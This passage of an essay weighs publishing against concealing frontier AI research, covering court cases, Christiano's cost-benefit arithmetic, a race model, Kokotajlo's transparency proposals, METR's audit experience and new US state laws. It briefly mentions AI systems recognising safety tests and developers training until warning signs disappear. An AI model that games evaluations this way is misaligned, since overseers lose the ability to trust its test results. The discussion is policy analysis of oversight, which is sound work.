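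In the United States, that student might have a constitutional right to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm with its source code. The State Department told him the code counted as a munition and he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held the same in another encryption case in 2000.

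These cases make a ban on publishing algorithms legally doubtful, but courts sometimes allow the government to restrict protected speech if the danger is grave enough, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on a ban like this one. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. They acknowledge that its constitutionality is also unresolved. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the supposed secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide it. Limits on training runs and chips would be easier to defend because they regulate what people do with computers rather than what they write.

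A ban might also stop the visible labs and let a secret one win, a possibility raised in *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*. A commenter who defended the plan replied that a ban would make secret projects rarer by cutting off their resources, but conceded that a badly designed ban might improve the odds for any that survived. The two disagreed mainly about how hard superintelligence is to build. If it takes huge data centres, inspectors can look for them. According to the post, it would be relatively easy to build, so holding back the large labs might clear the way for a small one.

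Governments can run secret projects too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued its weapons programme for about two decades, with tens of thousands of staff and dozens of sites. This shows how large a prohibited programme can grow without inspections. The convention had no inspection system, while the draft AI agreement would have a demanding one, so the comparison partly supports the draft.

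The post's author also worried that labs would race harder if they saw a ban coming. The defender accepted that some reckless projects might happen sooner, but thought this was better than having them later with more powerful systems. That reply depends on the ban arriving, because without it the extra racing would have brought no benefit.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement yet. As of mid-2025, they wrote, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. But delay makes the plan harder to carry out. Once existing models can do substantial AI research, stopping people from training new ones will no longer be enough, and inspectors will also have to monitor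 what the existing models are doing.

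## What would safety research and public oversight lose?

Paul Christiano shared some of Yudkowsky's worry about speeding up AI, but he thought keeping people ignorant of what AI systems can do was more dangerous. In a July 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that publishing this information reduces the risk from powerful AI even if it also attracts money to the field. He wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. He had helped start the group and was urging it to publish more.

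Christiano defended something much narrower than open capabilities research. He wanted testers to share the tasks they set, the results, and frank descriptions of what models do well and badly. He was mainly interested in language model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps. He would also share small improvements in agent design when testers could not easily separate them from the results, but he was not arguing for publishing better ways to train the underlying models. On Yudkowsky's scale of disclosure, most of what Christiano would share is closer to a public demonstration than to a paper on the method.

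### A day now against a day later

Christiano first asked how much harm it does to speed up work on agents. Few people were working on them in 2023, so he expected that many easy improvements remained. Making them early leaves fewer for later, when more money arrives. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day this way would slow later progress by about half a day.

He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. Counted in present days, the net effect is:

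−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the time given back ranging from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0, the result is −1 + 0 × 2 = −1, so the world loses a day. At 0.9, it is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8, so the world gains 0.8 days. The result therefore changes sign within the range he found reasonable, and the inputs are his judgements, not measurements.

The 0.5 figure may also be out of date. Christiano pointed out that speeding up everything by a day must bring advanced AI exactly a day closer, so the average time given back across all kinds of progress is zero. Progress in neglected areas gives some time back, while progress in crowded areas takes more away. Companies now invest heavily in agents, so by his reasoning an improvement published today probably gives back less time than it would have in 2023.

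His case for sharing also counts the value of knowing what models can do, which that sum leaves out, so it doesn't depend on the sum being zero. He made "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration. Developers who underestimate a system may protect it poorly, or may trust a safety test that the system can recognise as a test. Governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. The people pushing hardest for progress already know their models well, so he expected outsiders to learn more from publication than those people would. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the benefits or the harms.

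Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed in the comments that sharing was probably good overall, but disputed Christiano's claim that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano thought people could more easily oversee an agent built from steps they could read than a larger model that did everything internally. Habryka expected developers to instead train whole agents on complicated tasks, rewarding them for success, and he thought this would make the agents very hard to audit or align.

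Christiano replied that he had meant only agents whose reasoning people can read, and revised the post to say so. Developers have since done much of the training that Habryka predicted, although models have also come to rely on written reasoning, as Christiano predicted. The objection weakens the argument for helping to develop agents much more than the argument for telling people what agents can do. Christiano thought the second argument was sufficient by itself.

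Another reader worried that labs would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests. The group answered that it had published only how many of the tested agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare different labs' models.

### When rivals can see each other's progress

Whether rivals become more reckless when they can see each other's progress is the subject of a mathematical model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each must decide how much speed to give up for safety. The model uses these quantities:

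- Capability, x, is what a state starts with. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, is a number from 0 to 1 that the state chooses. If the state wins, s is the probability that the technology works and 1 − s is the probability of a disaster that hurts both sides equally.
- Performance, k, equals x − s, so every bit of safety slows the state down.
- Decisiveness, m, measures how much a lead in performance improves the odds of winning.
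- Enmity, η, measures how much a state minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, and a disaster is worth 0.

The probability that state 1 wins is e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)). A state with a lead of 0.1 in performance has about a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, about 65% if m is 6, and about 99% if m is 50. Cutting corners is therefore far more tempting in a decisive race, where m is high.

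Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. States that learn they are far apart compete less hard, because the laggard has little chance and the leader is far enough ahead to be careful. States that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. In the case they plotted (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9), publicity made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

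The danger is clearest when the better performer always wins. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one ahead by only 0.09 chooses 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

The Cold War suggests that disclosing capabilities can either prevent a race or start one. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving how many it had, and the United States rushed to build its own because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that rush. But the launch of Sputnik publicly showed two close rivals where they stood, and it started the space race.

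Applied to AI, the model partly supports both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the final stages of a race and with technologies that improve on existing ones. That seems to fit today's leading labs better than the field a decade ago, so hiding scores might help most near the end of a race. They also found that risk rises when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, which is the situation Yudkowsky fears.

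But the model leaves out the main harm in Yudkowsky's argument, that publishing results helps rivals catch up, because it treats each state's capability as fixed. It also has only two competitors, while he worried about the third and fourth. In a summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

### Kokotajlo changes his mind

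Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. He used to think, much as Yudkowsky does, that openness would feed a race that somebody careless or power-hungry would win. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explained why he changed his mind.

One reason was that he now expected rivals to race about as hard as they could regardless of what a lab announced. He also expected the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI through spying. He noted that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, the states in the race model already know each other's capabilities, and secrecy mainly hides them from the public.

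He also worried about who would check the system. He guessed that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it, and he expected leaders to stay quiet for longer once they had AGI. At the rate of progress METR measured in 2026, a model three to nine months ahead could complete tasks roughly two to six times as long as those the best public model could complete.

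Only a few dozen people would then work on making the system safe and checking whether it was. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Yudkowsky wanted silos to stop leaks, but they also exclude people who might notice a fatal mistake.

Kokotajlo's remaining reason was the risk that whoever built AGI would abuse the power it gave them. He had thought the best protection was for good people to build it first, but he now thought even they might abuse that power, for example by asking their AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made earlier. Yudkowsky says little about this danger in his argument.

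Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which labs would keep the trained parameters private, but the public would know what the latest systems could do, and outside scientists could study them and criticise the safety case, the developer's argument that a system is safe enough. He suggested that a lab whose models exceeded certain test scores should publish its best internal results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using, and let employees criticise its safety case in public. He thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though that figure is another guess, and he was not confident in the details of the proposal.

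### What disclosure gives away

One commenter replied that Kokotajlo's measures would still help competitors a lot. Published scores and employees who talk about their work would show which lines of research worked, which would help other companies raise money to pursue them. Outside access could also make distillation easier. If the companies that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety, forced disclosure might hurt the most careful companies.

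A defender of the proposal answered that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public lacks a credible source and can dismiss the rumours as hype. The commenter accepted that companies would probably spend more on safety with more transparency. The two still disagreed about how much disclosure would speed up rivals, and neither had data.

Soares instead doubted whether anyone would do anything useful with the information. He said so in reply to Ajeya Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do. She expected this to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, so she asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether it would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had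 no idea and one leaned negative.

This suggests that Christiano's view was common among the people Cotra asked. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because Cotra chose whom to ask, the answers were not anonymous, and her employer was a major funder of the field. More than a third of respondents also found the question difficult.

Soares was one of the four with no idea. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do, but he feared that tests would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. Even if the tests worked, he wrote, "I don't think we have any workable plan for reacting". He expected developers either to train their systems until the warning signs disappeared, or to realise that they were in deep trouble and needed a very different approach. He would have preferred to put the effort into firm limits on capabilities, with tests helping to set and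 enforce them.

Soares's answer doesn't support hiding test results. Publishing a warning does little good if nobody would react to it, but hiding it doesn't give anyone a better plan. MIRI's later campaign for a legal ban also depends on leaders acting once they understand the danger, and capability tests are one way to convince them.

### Publishing the methods as well

The AI Futures Project has since gone much further than Kokotajlo's compromise. Its *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also includes "total research transparency", under which anyone could immediately see almost all AI algorithms, code and experiments. Developers would still have to guard the trained parameters. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid countries from publishing some of the research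 that Plan A would require companies to reveal.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains the reasoning. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials who want to know whether a new method is dangerous currently have to ask employees of the company they are regulating. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check the answer. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if they had to share it immediately. The supplement's example is AI systems that reason in a form people can't read. Each company has a reason to explore this in case a competitor does, even if all of them would prefer to avoid it.

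The supplement gives very rough guesses for how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders:

| Arrangement | Share leaked |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% |
| Researchers work at guarded sites but can go home, and auditors publish censored reports | 47% |
| Researchers stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | 14% |

If these guesses are about right, ordinary secrecy protects only about half of a lab's new methods, because researchers remember ideas when they leave the building. To keep most of its methods secret, a lab would have to confine its researchers.

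Critics on the forums where the project discussed Plan A objected that it does not stop the search for more efficient algorithms. If someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, the whole world would learn of it under Plan A. One critic wanted penalties for researchers who share discoveries. A defender pointed out that Plan A is meant to get most progress from larger computers and lets governments agree to ban dangerous lines of research. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if governments would support them, but he thought that restricting what researchers say would make the public worse at judging the risks.

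In the comments on *AI 2040*, other readers pointed out that people could use published methods to upgrade open-weight models they had already downloaded. They also noted that a company might still race for the advantage of using a method first, and that nobody can reverse the disclosure if the policy turns out badly. This last point seems especially strong, because a lab that keeps a method secret can still publish it later. Total transparency therefore depends on governments keeping control of the large computers for as long as the published methods remain dangerous.

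Plan A would ban new open-weight models but require algorithms to be shared so that many companies could build comparable systems. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), which mostly defends the plan, warns that a government could pass the ban and drop the sharing requirement. That would concentrate power, which Plan A is partly meant to prevent.

### Checking a lab without publishing its methods

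Scientists usually publish their methods so that others can look for mistakes, repeat the work and build on it. When the work could endanger the public, openness also helps citizens, courts and legislators hold those responsible for it to account. This norm has never been absolute. American physicists, for example, began concealing their results on nuclear fission around 1940, when a bomb started to look possible.

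The different purposes of openness also require different disclosures. A scientist needs the method to repeat a training run, but may need only access to the finished model to check a claim about what it does. The public does not need to know how to build a company's product to judge whether the company kept its safety promises, as long as somebody trustworthy has seen the evidence.

That last condition is hard to meet. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR evaluator described a months-long study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. The evaluators had to show in advance why each question mattered to that risk, so they could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could censor what METR published.

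For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. Once the group could consult more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. This is a first-hand example of the loss Kokotajlo feared, although it doesn't show that the missed points would have changed METR's conclusions. The evaluator favoured total transparency but thought it politically unlikely, and expected that outside auditors with more access could still achieve a lot.

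Three American states have chosen narrower disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

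An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

None of these laws makes a company publish its training methods, and California's lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they release. A lab could therefore keep its capabilities research closed, as Yudkowsky wants, and still tell the public how it manages danger. How much the public learns will depend on what companies remove and how much they show their auditors. The laws don't require companies to let thousands of outside researchers study their unreleased models, as Kokotajlo's compromise would.
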